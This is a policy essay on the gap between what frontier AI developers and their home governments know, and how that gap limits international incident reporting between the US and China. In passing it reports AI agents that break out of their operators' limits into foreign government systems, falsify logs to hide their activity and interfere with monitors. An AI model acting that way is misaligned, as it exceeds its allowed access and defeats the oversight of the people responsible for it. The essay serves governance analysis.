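# What governments know about their own frontier AI developers, and how it limits what they can tell other states

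## How information about an AI developer reaches a foreign government

At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a US-China communication channel for AI incidents, as Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, later described it as a direct way for either government to quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). But in both countries, those models mostly belong to companies, and it is not obvious how either government would learn of an incident in order to warn the other.

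Any governments that try to inform one another about their developers' capabilities, safety practices and incidents (international transparency) face the same difficulty. A frontier AI developer, or "developer" for short, is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable of the day. Examples are OpenAI and Anthropic in the United States and DeepSeek in China. A developer's home government is the national government of the country where it is headquartered. The developer nearly always knows more about its systems than its home government does, and the knowledge gap is the difference between what the two know.

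Governments lack knowledge of frontier AI partly because they did not build it. Kim (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum*, contrasts AI with the early internet, which began as a US Defense Department project. A government agency set the research agenda and federal agencies defined the protocols, so officials understood the technology first-hand. Private firms built today's large language models with private capital, and Kim cites Stanford University's AI Index, which traces nearly 90 per cent of the notable models released in 2024 to industry. Regulators in some other industries make up for such a disadvantage with legal powers. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, point to aviation authorities, which can carry out sweeping inspections of new aircraft technology, and to financial regulators, which have privileged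 access to new products before they reach the market. They argue that governments get caught off guard without comparable powers over AI, and give the example of the European Union's AI Act, whose early drafts did not address foundation models (the large general-purpose models behind chatbots).

### The chain and its three lags

Suppose an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision, is working on an exercise inside a developer's own systems when it finds a way onto the open internet and enters a government database in another country. This would be a control incident, an event in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that breach the limits its operator set. (Something similar happened in June 2026, when an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service.) For the foreign government to hear of the incident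 through official channels, the developer has to notice it and tell its home government, which then has to pass the news on.

A foreign government may hear nothing about an incident because the developer itself has not noticed it. A company that runs many agents at once cannot have a person watch each one, so it relies on logs and automated monitors, which agents can interfere with. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that in one 2026 break-in, agents built with OpenAI models tried to conceal their activity by falsifying logs. Some of that year's breaches came to light only months later, according to *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026), an analysis for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group.

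A developer may also know about an incident and not report it. The reason may be innocent, for example that engineers are still working out what happened or that nobody at the company is sure which agency to tell. But a report can also bring lawsuits, investigations and bad publicity, and where no law sets a deadline, the company decides when to report. Al-Sayed notes that some hacking incidents became known only because the companies reported them, so outsiders cannot know how many went unreported.

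A home government that learns of an incident may keep it to itself. It may judge the incident too small to mention, or prefer not to show a rival where its companies are weak. Its agencies may also fail to put together what each of them knows. Kolt and colleagues list what a government body needs to receive sensitive reports from developers: the security to protect them, the technical competence to understand them, the authority and resources to act on them, and enough independence to act impartially. They suggest that different agencies, such as those for cybersecurity and biosecurity, might receive different reports. That seems sensible domestically, but it adds a step when informing a foreign government, because diplomats must first collect the facts from several agencies, whose staff may not have recognised that the matter had a foreign side.

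Every one of these steps takes time, even when nothing goes wrong. The detection lag is the time from an event to the developer's discovery of it. The reporting lag runs from that discovery to the moment the home government learns of it, and the notification lag from there to the moment the foreign government does. What the foreign government experiences is the sum:

total delay = detection lag + reporting lag + notification lag

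A channel between governments can shorten only the time the home government takes to reach its counterpart. Suppose a developer needs thirty days to discover an intrusion and three more to report it, and the home government then needs two days to reach the foreign government. The foreign government hears after thirty-five days, and a hotline that eliminated the two-day delay would reduce that only to thirty-three. Two days is realistic, since the Defense Telephone Link between Washington and Beijing requires 48 hours' notice for a call, according to Karson and Koh in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a set of proposals from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank.

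Losses compound from step to step, even when no single step looks especially weak. If a developer notices four-fifths of its incidents and reports four-fifths of those, and the home government passes on four-fifths of the reports it receives, the foreign government hears of about half of the incidents (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51).

The foreign government also has trouble interpreting silence. If it hears nothing, there may have been no incident, the developer may have missed or hidden one, or the home government may be withholding the report. Asking directly does not settle the matter, because officials who deny knowing of an incident in good faith, having never been told of one, sound the same as officials who are lying. Karson and Koh make a similar point when they warn that poor visibility at home, on either side, could lead to confusion or misperception between the two governments.

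### Four kinds of information, and who holds each first

Governments might want to tell each other about more than incidents, the example used so far. Kolt and colleagues sort what developers could report into development and deployment, risks and harms, and mitigations. A slightly different division is more useful for working out who learns what first: a model's capabilities, its internal deployment, the developer's safety measures, and incidents.

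Capabilities are what a model can do, including dangerous things such as finding and exploiting flaws in software or helping someone to make a biological weapon. The developer usually learns of these first, from tests during and after training. But developers do not fully understand what they have made. As Kim puts it, they scale up their models, observe what emerges and adjust. A government may know something that the developer does not, because an official tester with classified knowledge of cyber operations or nuclear weapons may recognise a dangerous answer that the company's staff would miss. Once a model is on sale, outside researchers and foreign governments can test it too, so the developer's head start on released models is temporary.

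Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, whether or not it releases the model. A company may use an unreleased model to write its software, run its experiments or help train its successor. Customers don't see this use and outsiders can't test it, so only the developer has the information until it chooses or is required to share it. Kolt and colleagues propose that developers describe to governments their current and upcoming training runs and the domains in which they deploy their models, though their table doesn't list internal use separately. They would share this category of information only with government because it is commercially sensitive. If a company's domestic competitors should not see such details, its home government is unlikely to want to give them to a foreign rival. Internal deployment may therefore be the hardest of the four kinds both to learn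 about and to pass on.

Safety measures include training meant to keep a model within its instructions, filters that block dangerous requests, monitoring of agents, security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy), and the procedures managers use to decide whether to go ahead. The developer designs all of these and is the first to know whether they work. Outsiders can test a filter by attacking it, but they cannot see whether staff followed a review procedure, so the reports that Kolt and colleagues propose would cover cases where internal procedures failed or the company did not adopt them. Kolt and colleagues also concede that the boundary between safety measures and capabilities is blurred, since a state-of-the-art alignment technique (a method for making a model behave as its makers intend) is both a safeguard and valuable know-how.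 A government that wanted to share only safety information with a rival would soon face this problem.

Definitions of an AI incident differ in what they cover. For the purposes of an emergency channel, Karson and Koh define one as a discrete event in which the malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour of an AI system endangers life or property so seriously that it demands an urgent, large-scale response. This includes a terrorist's misuse of a model, which is not a control incident, but excludes a control incident that did no great harm. Kolt and colleagues also include near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. A developer's informational advantage is greatest for near misses, because there is no victim to complain. When Kolt and colleagues wrote, the public AI Incident Database held more than 2,000 reports, but these covered only tangible harms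 from systems already in use.

The victim of a serious incident may notice it before the developer does. If the victim is abroad, the information can travel in the reverse of the usual order, from the foreign government to the home government and only then to the company whose agent was responsible. Incidents are therefore the one kind of information that a foreign government may have before the developer or its home government, although it will have evidence of an intrusion without an explanation of it.

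### Why theorists expect shared information to help

The standard account of why governments go to this trouble comes from the American political scientist Robert Keohane. In *After Hegemony* (1984), he asked why self-interested states cooperate, and how they can continue to do so after the dominant power that set up the arrangements has declined. He started from the observation that states often fail to act on common interests because each is unsure what the others are doing or will do. He took the idea from the economics of market failure. Buyers who cannot tell a sound used car from a bad one will not pay a sound car's price for any of them, so the owners of sound cars keep theirs, and sales that would have benefited both sides never take place.

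Keohane saw the same problem among governments in three forms. One party to a bargain may know more about it than the other. An agreement may encourage governments to behave badly by protecting them from the consequences, which economists call moral hazard. And some governments make promises that they turn out to be unable to keep, which he called irresponsibility. International regimes, the sets of rules and procedures that states agree on for some area of their relations, reduce these problems by making reliable information easier to obtain. A government that can see what the others are doing does not have to assume the worst of them, and one that expects to deal with the same partners again has reason to protect its reputation. In the case of AI, two governments might each be willing to make their developers test new models more carefully if the other did the same. Neither would do so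 while it suspected that the other's companies were racing ahead, but regular, credible reports could remove that suspicion.

The argument implicitly assumes that the state already holds the information and only has to decide whether to share it. This is close to true in arms control, but it is the argument's weak point when applied to AI. The usual model for an AI incident channel is the pair of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in 1987, which exchange notices about the implementation of arms control treaties. As Al-Sayed observes, the state that sent such a notice was responsible for the action it described, and had itself generated and understood the information. A government that announces a missile test has ordered the test, whereas a government that announces an AI incident is repeating what a company told it.

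This is consistent with Keohane's argument, and his idea of irresponsibility fits the case well. A government with no reliable way of learning about serious incidents cannot keep a promise to report all of them, however honest its officials are. Diplomacy might narrow this knowledge gap. Al-Sayed thinks that having to fill in standard notices could force governments to resolve technical and organisational questions they have so far avoided, and that domestic rules might follow.

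### How a government finds out

A home government can narrow the gap through an access agreement, in which a developer voluntarily lets a government body test a model, often before release. In the United States that body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. The British government's body for testing frontier models is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements cover testing both before and after release, and developers may hand over versions with some or all of the safeguards removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Removing safeguards lets testers see what a model could do if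 someone got past its refusals. Access agreements are well suited to finding out about capabilities. They are less useful for other kinds of information, because even a thorough test does not show what the company uses the model for internally or what has recently gone wrong, and the company can leave a voluntary agreement.

The alternative is a reporting duty, which legally requires a developer to give specified information to a public authority. An early example, in President Biden's 2023 executive order, required companies to tell the federal government about their training of powerful models, who owned and possessed the model weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm. According to Kolt and colleagues, the duty applied at first to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly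 genetic sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which is both a state regulator and an organ of the Communist Party, issues AI regulations and oversees the security assessments that models go through before deployment. A reporting duty can cover matters that testing does not, such as internal deployment and near misses, and can limit the reporting lag by setting a deadline. However, what it covers depends on how the law is drafted, and a company cannot report something it has not noticed.

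People who have thought about international transparency disagree about how much access to its own developers' information a government needs before it can usefully talk to other governments. One view is that mandatory reporting at home must come first. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that Washington and Beijing would both need systems requiring their major companies to report serious incidents before they could agree on when to notify each other. A second view, closer to American practice in 2026, is that voluntary access gives a government enough to work with. A third view is that the main obstacle is the rivalry between the governments and their failure to agree on what deserves a warning, so better knowledge at home would not by itself lead them to share it.

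## The case that mandatory reporting at home must come first

Triolo states this view most plainly, putting domestic reporting first and a shared threshold for notification second. He suggested to VOA that dedicated technical staff could do the work, in the existing AI safety institutes or in new regulatory bodies. He thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country.

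This was a comment to a reporter, and Triolo did not defend it at length. Other writers have said more about what governments know about AI, and their reasoning can be assembled into an argument for his position:

1. A government can tell others only what it knows.
2. Developers hold most of what other governments would want to hear, and usually hold it first.
3. Developers will not reliably hand over the damaging or commercially valuable part of it unless a law obliges them to.
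4. A government without such a law therefore cannot be sure of keeping a promise to inform others.
5. Such a promise is worth little to other governments and may mislead them, because they may take silence to mean that nothing has happened.

The conclusion is that a government should create reporting duties at home before it commits to reporting to other states. The premises, if true, show that international reporting will not work well without domestic law, but they don't show that the law has to exist before the agreement.

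### How far the argument's supporters go

The second premise is the least disputed. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone, then a researcher at Cambridge, and Jack Clark of Anthropic argued that AI kept surprising governments because officials lacked detailed and timely information about it, and that occasional expert meetings were too slow to fix this. They wanted governments to have their own staff measure AI systems continuously. Otherwise, they predicted, the gap between what companies and officials knew would grow, new products would surprise policymakers, and governments would pass hurried, badly informed laws.

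Whittlestone and Clark support the diagnosis behind the reporting-first view, but they did not propose to compel anyone to report. They explain in a footnote that governments would study what was commercially available, with no more access to corporate information than an ordinary customer could expect. That left plenty to study in 2021, when developers published much of their research and an official could estimate from a paper how much computing power a system had used. But governments could not have studied internal deployment or incidents that companies kept quiet.

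*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sets out the fullest plan for building upwards from national rules. Companies planning to train a model above a threshold of computing power would notify their government beforehand, describe their protections against theft, report on their large data centres and share the results of safety tests. These duties could become stricter over time, and companies might have to submit a risk assessment instead of just giving notice of a training run, and eventually ask for permission. The national testing institutes would align their methods, and an international agency would later check that states were following the common standard. In one of Belfield's examples, an institute tells another that a certain company intends to begin training on 1 September. The institute could share this only if the company had told it.

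Belfield wrote in September 2024, four months before Trump revoked Biden's executive order, and expected the early national rules to create pressure to close loopholes. Domestic reporting is a poor foundation for international agreements if a new president can end it by executive order.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) makes a similar recommendation for a different reason. Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that studies catastrophic risks from AI. He asks what governments must do now to be able to restrain AI development later. At a minimum, he would require developers to report capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles, and would protect whistleblowers. Governments could add outside audits, staff interviews, and permanent inspectors like those the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission posts at power plants. He warns that without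 such visibility, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed.

Barnett also wants states to exchange the locations of major data centres and updates on internal capabilities. He does not require domestic reporting to come first. He believes nobody will recognise the point at which restraint becomes impossible until it has passed, which is a reason to start both at once.

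Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2023) argued in *National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence*, a submission to the White House science office, that the US should require developers to report large training runs, but they suggested starting with a voluntary pilot in which a few companies would share information on computing power and capability tests. Of these writers, only Triolo says that domestic reporting must come first. The others agree that governments need more information from developers, and most think the law should eventually require developers to provide it.

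### Would developers report without a law?

The argument depends on its third premise. Kolt and colleagues say a developer may hold back because a report could lead to lawsuits or bad publicity or reveal trade secrets, and because no company wants to take such risks without assurance that its competitors will do the same. That need for assurance is the best argument for a legal duty to report, because a rule that binds every developer leaves none at a disadvantage for being candid.

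Kolt and colleagues do not conclude that a law is necessary, and propose ways to make either voluntary or regulated reporting work. Under the voluntary route, competitors would see some reports only in anonymised form, while trusted government bodies would see the names. Companies could also pay a deposit and get it back in instalments as they took part in good faith. Under the regulatory route, the law would shield companies from liability for what they reported, fund the agency that received the reports, and penalise negligent or deliberate misreporting.

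They also warn that a company required to disclose its safety test results may test less rigorously. The knowledge gap would then shrink partly because the developer knew less, and a foreign government would be no better informed. This is why the shield from liability matters, and why a duty to report results probably has to come with a duty to carry out the tests.

Kolt and colleagues would have the law give other developers and independent experts, as well as the government, access to information about risks, harms and safeguards. For cybersecurity, they list cases where a model broke into a network or took private data without permission, thefts and leaks of model weights, and evidence that a model can copy itself. A report of a safety incident would describe the hazardous use but leave out the model's architecture, training methods, computing power and data. They designed this format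 to protect companies from domestic rivals, but it would also suit diplomacy, since a government could send such a report abroad without first removing most of its contents.

They leave open whether a developer must report at fixed times before and after release or when a model crosses a threshold of capability or risk. This is a serious omission for incidents, where the reporting lag matters most.

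### Chemical weapons: the American declarations that came three years late

The closest precedent for states making promises about information in private hands is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect on 29 April 1997. Many industrial chemicals can also be used in weapons, so the convention requires each state to declare the plants on its territory that make or handle certain listed chemicals. The information follows the same route as it would for AI. American companies send their declarations to the government, which submits a national declaration to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, according to a guide from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The OPCW may then inspect some of the plants.

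The convention gave states 30 days from its entry into force to submit their first industry declarations, so the American ones were due at the end of May 1997. The United States had ratified on 25 April, according to the Federal Register's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (2006), but had not yet passed the law it needed to collect the information from companies. Congress passed that law on 21 October 1998, authorising the government to demand declarations from the chemical industry and access for inspectors. The Commerce Department published its detailed rules in the Federal Register on 30 December 1999. The first declarations reached the OPCW in March 2000, according to BIS. *Chemical and biological weapon*, a survey by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, puts them in April and says the United States was in "technical noncompliance" until then.

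The industry declarations were therefore almost three years late. The legislation and the rules took 32 of the 35 months between the convention's entry into force and March 2000. Companies and officials then needed only about three months to produce the declarations. The government had declared its own chemical weapons long before, since it could count them without a new law.

Industry does not seem to have been the obstacle. The main trade association of American chemical manufacturers had supported ratification, and BIS's *U.S. Submits Information for Chemical Weapons Convention; Inspections Begin this Month* (2000) credits the companies with good cooperation. Even with that support, the United States did not produce a national declaration until there was a law. Companies may well have wanted a law themselves, as much because it would protect their business secrets as because it would oblige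 them to report.

After that the system worked steadily. Steve Goldman, the Commerce Department official in charge, said in a 2002 speech that his office processed more than 700 declarations a year and had hosted 35 inspections since May 2000. The process also involves the State Department, which forwards the declarations to The Hague, as the Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group, reported when the rules came out.

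This is good evidence for the third and fourth premises, but chemical declarations cover named substances and known plants, mostly annually. They show that a government may need a law to gather routine information from companies, but not that a law will help it learn of an accident promptly.

### Nuclear safeguards: accounts first, and a weaker promise about private research

Nuclear safeguards are the accounts and inspections through which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. In practice, the domestic system comes first. The IAEA's standard agreement for Non-Proliferation Treaty members without nuclear weapons, published in 1972, requires each state to establish and maintain its own system of accounting for nuclear material, whose findings the inspectors then verify. The state must submit its initial report within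 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect, so it needs working accounts almost immediately.

The same agreement requires a special report, without delay, if an unusual incident leads the state to believe that more than a specified amount of material may have gone missing. This is the nearest nuclear equivalent of an AI incident notice. But nuclear officials can weigh uranium and plutonium, and if a plant's stock does not match its records of what came in and went out, they know something is wrong even when the operator has kept quiet. They could not check an AI agent's behaviour this way, so an AI reporting duty would depend much more on the company's honesty and alertness. The hardware inventories Barnett wants would, however, allow a similar check on chips.

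In 1997 the IAEA approved the Model Additional Protocol, largely in response to the discovery that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme. The protocol extends reporting to research on the nuclear fuel cycle that involves no nuclear material. Under Article 2, a state must declare such research if it funds, specifically authorises or controls the work, or if someone carries it out on the state's behalf. For other such research, including private projects, the state need only make "every reasonable effort" to provide information, and only about enrichment, reprocessing and the treatment of certain wastes.

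This is an alternative to the reporting-first approach. The drafters limited the promise to what a state could be expected to find out, rather than insisting that every state acquire the power to learn about all private research. A government that tried and failed to find something out would therefore not have broken its promise. Two governments could agree on a similar clause for AI without waiting for legislation.

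A promise of reasonable effort would be much weaker for AI than it is in the nuclear protocol. There it applies only to privately run research, a small part of what the protocol covers, and firm obligations deal with the rest. In the United States and the United Kingdom, private companies do nearly all frontier AI development, so the promise would apply to almost everything. It would also be unclear whether a government that has chosen not to pass a reporting law is making every reasonable effort.

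### Health: surveillance and notification in one text

The International Health Regulations, which the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted in 2005, deal with sudden events and so resemble an AI incident channel more closely. Under Article 6, a state must notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event that may amount to a public health emergency of international concern. An annex lists four diseases, including smallpox and SARS, that always require notice. For other events, officials ask whether the impact is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether it may spread across borders, and whether it may lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two answers are yes, they must notify the WHO.

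The 24 hours begin only when the national authorities have assessed the event. They don't include the time a clinic takes to notice a strange illness and alert the capital, which in AI terms would be the detection lag and most of the reporting lag. Article 5 of the regulations deals with these lags separately, by requiring states to build the capacity to detect, assess and report events at every level from the local community upwards. A national authority must be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours.

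The drafters evidently agreed with the reporting-first view that notification depends on surveillance, but they did not require states to build surveillance before joining. The duty to notify applied from the start, in June 2007, while states had five years to develop the capacity and could ask for extensions. By late 2014, only about a third of the states had told the WHO that they met the minimum requirements.

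The regulations also let the WHO act on unofficial reports when a government does not know about an outbreak or does not disclose it. The WHO may ask the state concerned to verify such reports, and the state must give at least an initial reply within 24 hours. This proved necessary with Covid-19, when mandatory reporting within China did not lead to prompt notice abroad. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China had built a national system through which hospitals could report outbreaks directly to national authorities. Yet according to the WHO's timeline, its staff first learned of the Wuhan outbreak on 31 December 2019 from a statement on the city health commission's website. They asked the Chinese authorities for information the next day and received it on 3 January.

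An agreement on AI could let a government that found a foreign AI agent in its systems question the agent's home government, which would have to answer within a day. That would be useful when the victim notices an incident first, but the home government would still need a way to get the answer from the developer. A narrow law that required companies to answer official questions might be enough for this, and would be easier to pass than a general reporting duty.

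### Why governments fail to keep such promises

The late American declarations and the slow progress on health surveillance fit a pattern that Chayes and Chayes (1993) described in *On Compliance*. They argued that states seldom break treaties out of calculated self-interest. More often, the treaty's text is ambiguous, the changes it requires take time, or the state lacks the capacity to do what it promised.

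They explain the problem of capacity by contrasting two kinds of promise. In the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, governments promised not to test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Only states conduct such tests, and any state, however poor, can refrain from them. But when governments promise to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 30 per cent, power companies and drivers must change their behaviour. The state has to pass a law, write detailed regulations and enforce them, which takes technical judgement, competent officials and money. A promise to report on frontier AI is of this second kind.

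Their evidence on reporting comes from the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer. Four years after it was signed, only about half of the member states had fully met the requirement to report their annual consumption of chlorofluorocarbons, the main chemicals responsible for ozone damage. A group of experts found that most of the states that had not reported were developing countries that could not report without technical help.

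This supports the fourth premise of the reporting-first argument, but it excuses governments less than it may seem to. Unlike those countries, the home governments of the leading developers have money and competent officials. They may lack the legal power they need, but they can give it to themselves. Chayes and Chayes think it is perhaps appropriate to hold a state accountable for failing to take the formal legislative steps, however difficult its domestic politics. The United States in 1997 was such a state, and so would be a government that promised to report AI incidents and then passed no law.

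A law also does not guarantee that a government will know what its developers are doing. Chayes and Chayes note that Iraq's nuclear programme obtained supplies from companies in the United States and West Germany. Both countries had export controls, and presumably as much will and ability to enforce them as any government. Officials knew how to recognise the goods those companies were selling, whereas an agency that receives reports about AI would need specialists to notice what a report had left out.

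### If the treaty comes first

The three precedents also provide the main objection to the reporting-first view, because domestic reporting did not always come first. The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention before passing the law that made companies report. It passed that law because Article VII of the convention obliges every member to adopt the measures needed to carry out its obligations, including criminal legislation. Goldman called this requirement "paramount". The health regulations imposed the duties of surveillance and notification together. In the nuclear case the order varied. The leading nuclear states already had domestic controls when the IAEA began work in 1957, as Belfield observes, whereas many others set up their accounting systems because the Non-Proliferation Treaty required safeguards.

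The reporting-first view is wrong as a rule about which document governments must sign first. A treaty can give a legislature a new reason to act and can make the resulting law harder to abandon. Biden's executive order might have been harder to revoke if the United States had owed the reports to other countries. Chayes and Chayes describe agreements that began with modest duties and grew. The 1985 convention that preceded the Montreal Protocol asked states for little more than cooperation in research and exchanges of information. The 1987 protocol provided for halving chlorofluorocarbon consumption, and by 1990 the parties had agreed to phase the chemicals out completely.

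The view is still right about when reliable reporting can begin. The Chemical Weapons Convention applied to the United States for almost three years before the OPCW received any American industry declarations, and it could not have received one much sooner without a domestic law. If two governments agree to notify each other about AI incidents before requiring their own developers to report them, they should expect a similar period in which they lack the information they promised to share. They would do well to acknowledge this openly, as the International Health Regulations did by giving states five years to build capacity, because otherwise each may mistake the other's lack of capacity for bad faith.

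There is also a case for reversing Triolo's second step and agreeing on the threshold early. The Commerce Department could tell chemical companies exactly what to declare because the convention already listed the chemicals. If Washington and Beijing each wrote a reporting law first, they might define a serious incident differently, and one side's companies would never report some of the events the other side most wanted to hear about.

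The treaty-first route worked for chemicals because governments had a binding duty to legislate and enough time to do it. AI may offer neither condition. The US-China incident channel is an arrangement between two governments, and it obliges neither to pass a law. Chemical plants changed little between 1997 and 2000, but Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. Even at the slowest rate, it would fall 27-fold in three years. A model that took 10^26 operations to train when the governments signed would take about 4 × 10^24 by the time the first reports arrived, far below a reporting threshold that had seemed sensible at the start. Until those reports arrived, both governments would depend on what their developers chose to tell them.

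## The case for voluntary access, and what American testing agreements reveal

Supporters of voluntary access think a government can learn a great deal from what developers choose to show it. No federal law requires American developers to hand over models for testing. Yet CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on advanced unreleased models, according to NIST, the standards agency that houses it. CAISI announced its first access agreements in August 2024 and reached its fortieth evaluation less than 21 months later. By comparison, American officials needed 32 months to get the law and rules that let them collect chemical declarations from industry.

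A company may also be more candid with officials who cannot punish it. Some of the reasons Kolt and colleagues gave for keeping quiet no longer apply when testers cannot fine the company and have promised to keep its secrets. Anthropic describes working with CAISI and UK AISI on these terms in a post about the collaboration. It uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block dangerous requests, and it let the government testers see how these scored their attempts so that they could refine their attacks. The two sides were in touch daily at critical periods. A legislature can require a company to supply documents, but it would find it hard to require this kind of help from the company's engineers.

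This is Anthropic's description of its own conduct. It is good evidence that a developer can be candid without a law, but much weaker evidence that a law would make the same developer less candid. Banks, for example, talk constantly to supervisors who can fine them.

CAISI's agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and specialists from other agencies take part and compare notes through an interagency group, the TRAINS Taskforce. A columnist in Semafor's *View* defends the White House's secrecy about its testing plans on similar grounds. He thinks their real purpose is to give the government a head start on what is coming, which could help with both cyber attack and defence, and that any government would want to keep this private. However, a mandatory system could keep the same secrets. A head start is also useful only while other countries lack it, so his argument supports testing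 models but telling foreign governments nothing.

Finally, the terms of voluntary agreements can change about as fast as the models do. NIST describes the agreements as flexible enough to keep up with advances in AI. Laws tend to rely on fixed compute thresholds, such as the 10^26 operations in Biden's order or the 10^25 in the EU's AI Act. These thresholds become outdated as training gets more efficient, and De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, adds that developers can plan a training run to stay below them, or use cheap further training to change a model's capabilities. The parties to an agreement can amend it whenever they both want to. CAISI has already renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect directives from the commerce secretary and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, so a change in government can alter the terms as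 easily as a change in technology.

### How a test under an access agreement works

According to the trade news site MeriTalk, CAISI made its first testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute. It added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Meta was not among the companies it named.

Once a developer has given CAISI access to a model, testers may measure what it can do with its safeguards reduced or removed. They may also test whether the safeguards hold by trying to break them in the version that customers will get. If a model is dangerous without its safeguards but acceptable with them, the company's case for releasing it depends entirely on those safeguards.

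CAISI gives developers feedback that they may use to improve their products. NIST's description does not mention any power to delay a release. CAISI also tests products after release, which matters because attackers keep finding new ways around safeguards.

NIST announced the agreements without publishing their terms, so foreign governments can't tell from public sources how long testers have with a model, what the developer must hand over, or whether CAISI may share its findings abroad. NIST says the agreements help the government understand the state of international AI competition. An agency that tests models partly to see who is ahead has a reason not to share the results with a competing country.

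### What a test of a finished model cannot show

A test of this kind misses internal deployment, recent incidents and lapses in the developer's review procedures. Its results can also go out of date, because the developer can train the model further after the test and deploy a slightly different version.

Testing is also difficult because, as De Mooy points out, the capabilities that matter increasingly come from several models working together. An official who tests one model for two weeks will not see what a thousand copies of it do when they can exchange messages.

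An arrangement that OpenAI announced in autumn 2026 gives some idea of what fuller access involves. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI will let four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, work with some of the material its own researchers use, including checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training), source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with the engineers responsible. Apollo will study whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. It will have records of behaviour that OpenAI has flagged and of the company's interventions. METR will look at alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks.

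These four organisations may soon know more about OpenAI's internal systems than CAISI does. OpenAI presents their work mainly as a source of public reports. If those reports are the US government's only source, it will learn the findings on the same day as Beijing. Public reports would do more for international transparency than a confidential test, but only for what OpenAI is willing to have published.

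### The executive order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which extended voluntary access and moved much of the responsibility for it to the security agencies. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the text of the order, credits American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to burden the industry with regulation. An early draft would have made vetting mandatory, according to *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* (Tom's Hardware).

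The order covers only advanced cyber capabilities. It gave officials 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process (a set of secret tests) and to decide how well a model must score to count as a "covered frontier model". The Treasury shares this work with the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect civilian networks. The NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. NIST, and therefore CAISI, has only a consulting role. A model that could help someone to make a biological weapon, but was not unusually good at hacking, would not qualify.

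In outline, the process has these steps:

1. A developer with a model in training can ask the government whether it meets the definition.
2. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get early use of the model, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences.

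The 30 days come before the limited release to partners, so they may end well before the public launch. The order does not specify when the period starts or what happens if officials still have doubts when it ends. De Mooy proposes that release follow the review by default, unless the government can name a legal power to restrict the model and give its reasons.

The government's access is subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property, and to limits on how officials use and disclose what they learn. These terms help make it reasonable for a company to take part, but they may also prevent an official from telling an ally what the tests found. The order makes no exception for disclosure to foreign governments and does not require anyone to report an incident.

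The section ends by saying that it must not be read as authorising a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. De Mooy adds that an executive order could not have created such a requirement unless Congress had already granted the power to do so. Law firms that advise technology companies nevertheless told them to take the order seriously. Ropes & Gray (2026) described it as voluntary in form but noted how much institutional machinery it builds, and Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) said it could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight.

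The secret threshold has drawn the most criticism. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), another law firm, warned that the government could widen or narrow its review without telling the public. De Mooy compares the order with American export controls, under which the government for decades published the thresholds for regulating a product, such as an encryption program's key length, but kept its assessment methods secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch its errors. It suggests that federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities, should act as independent assessors.

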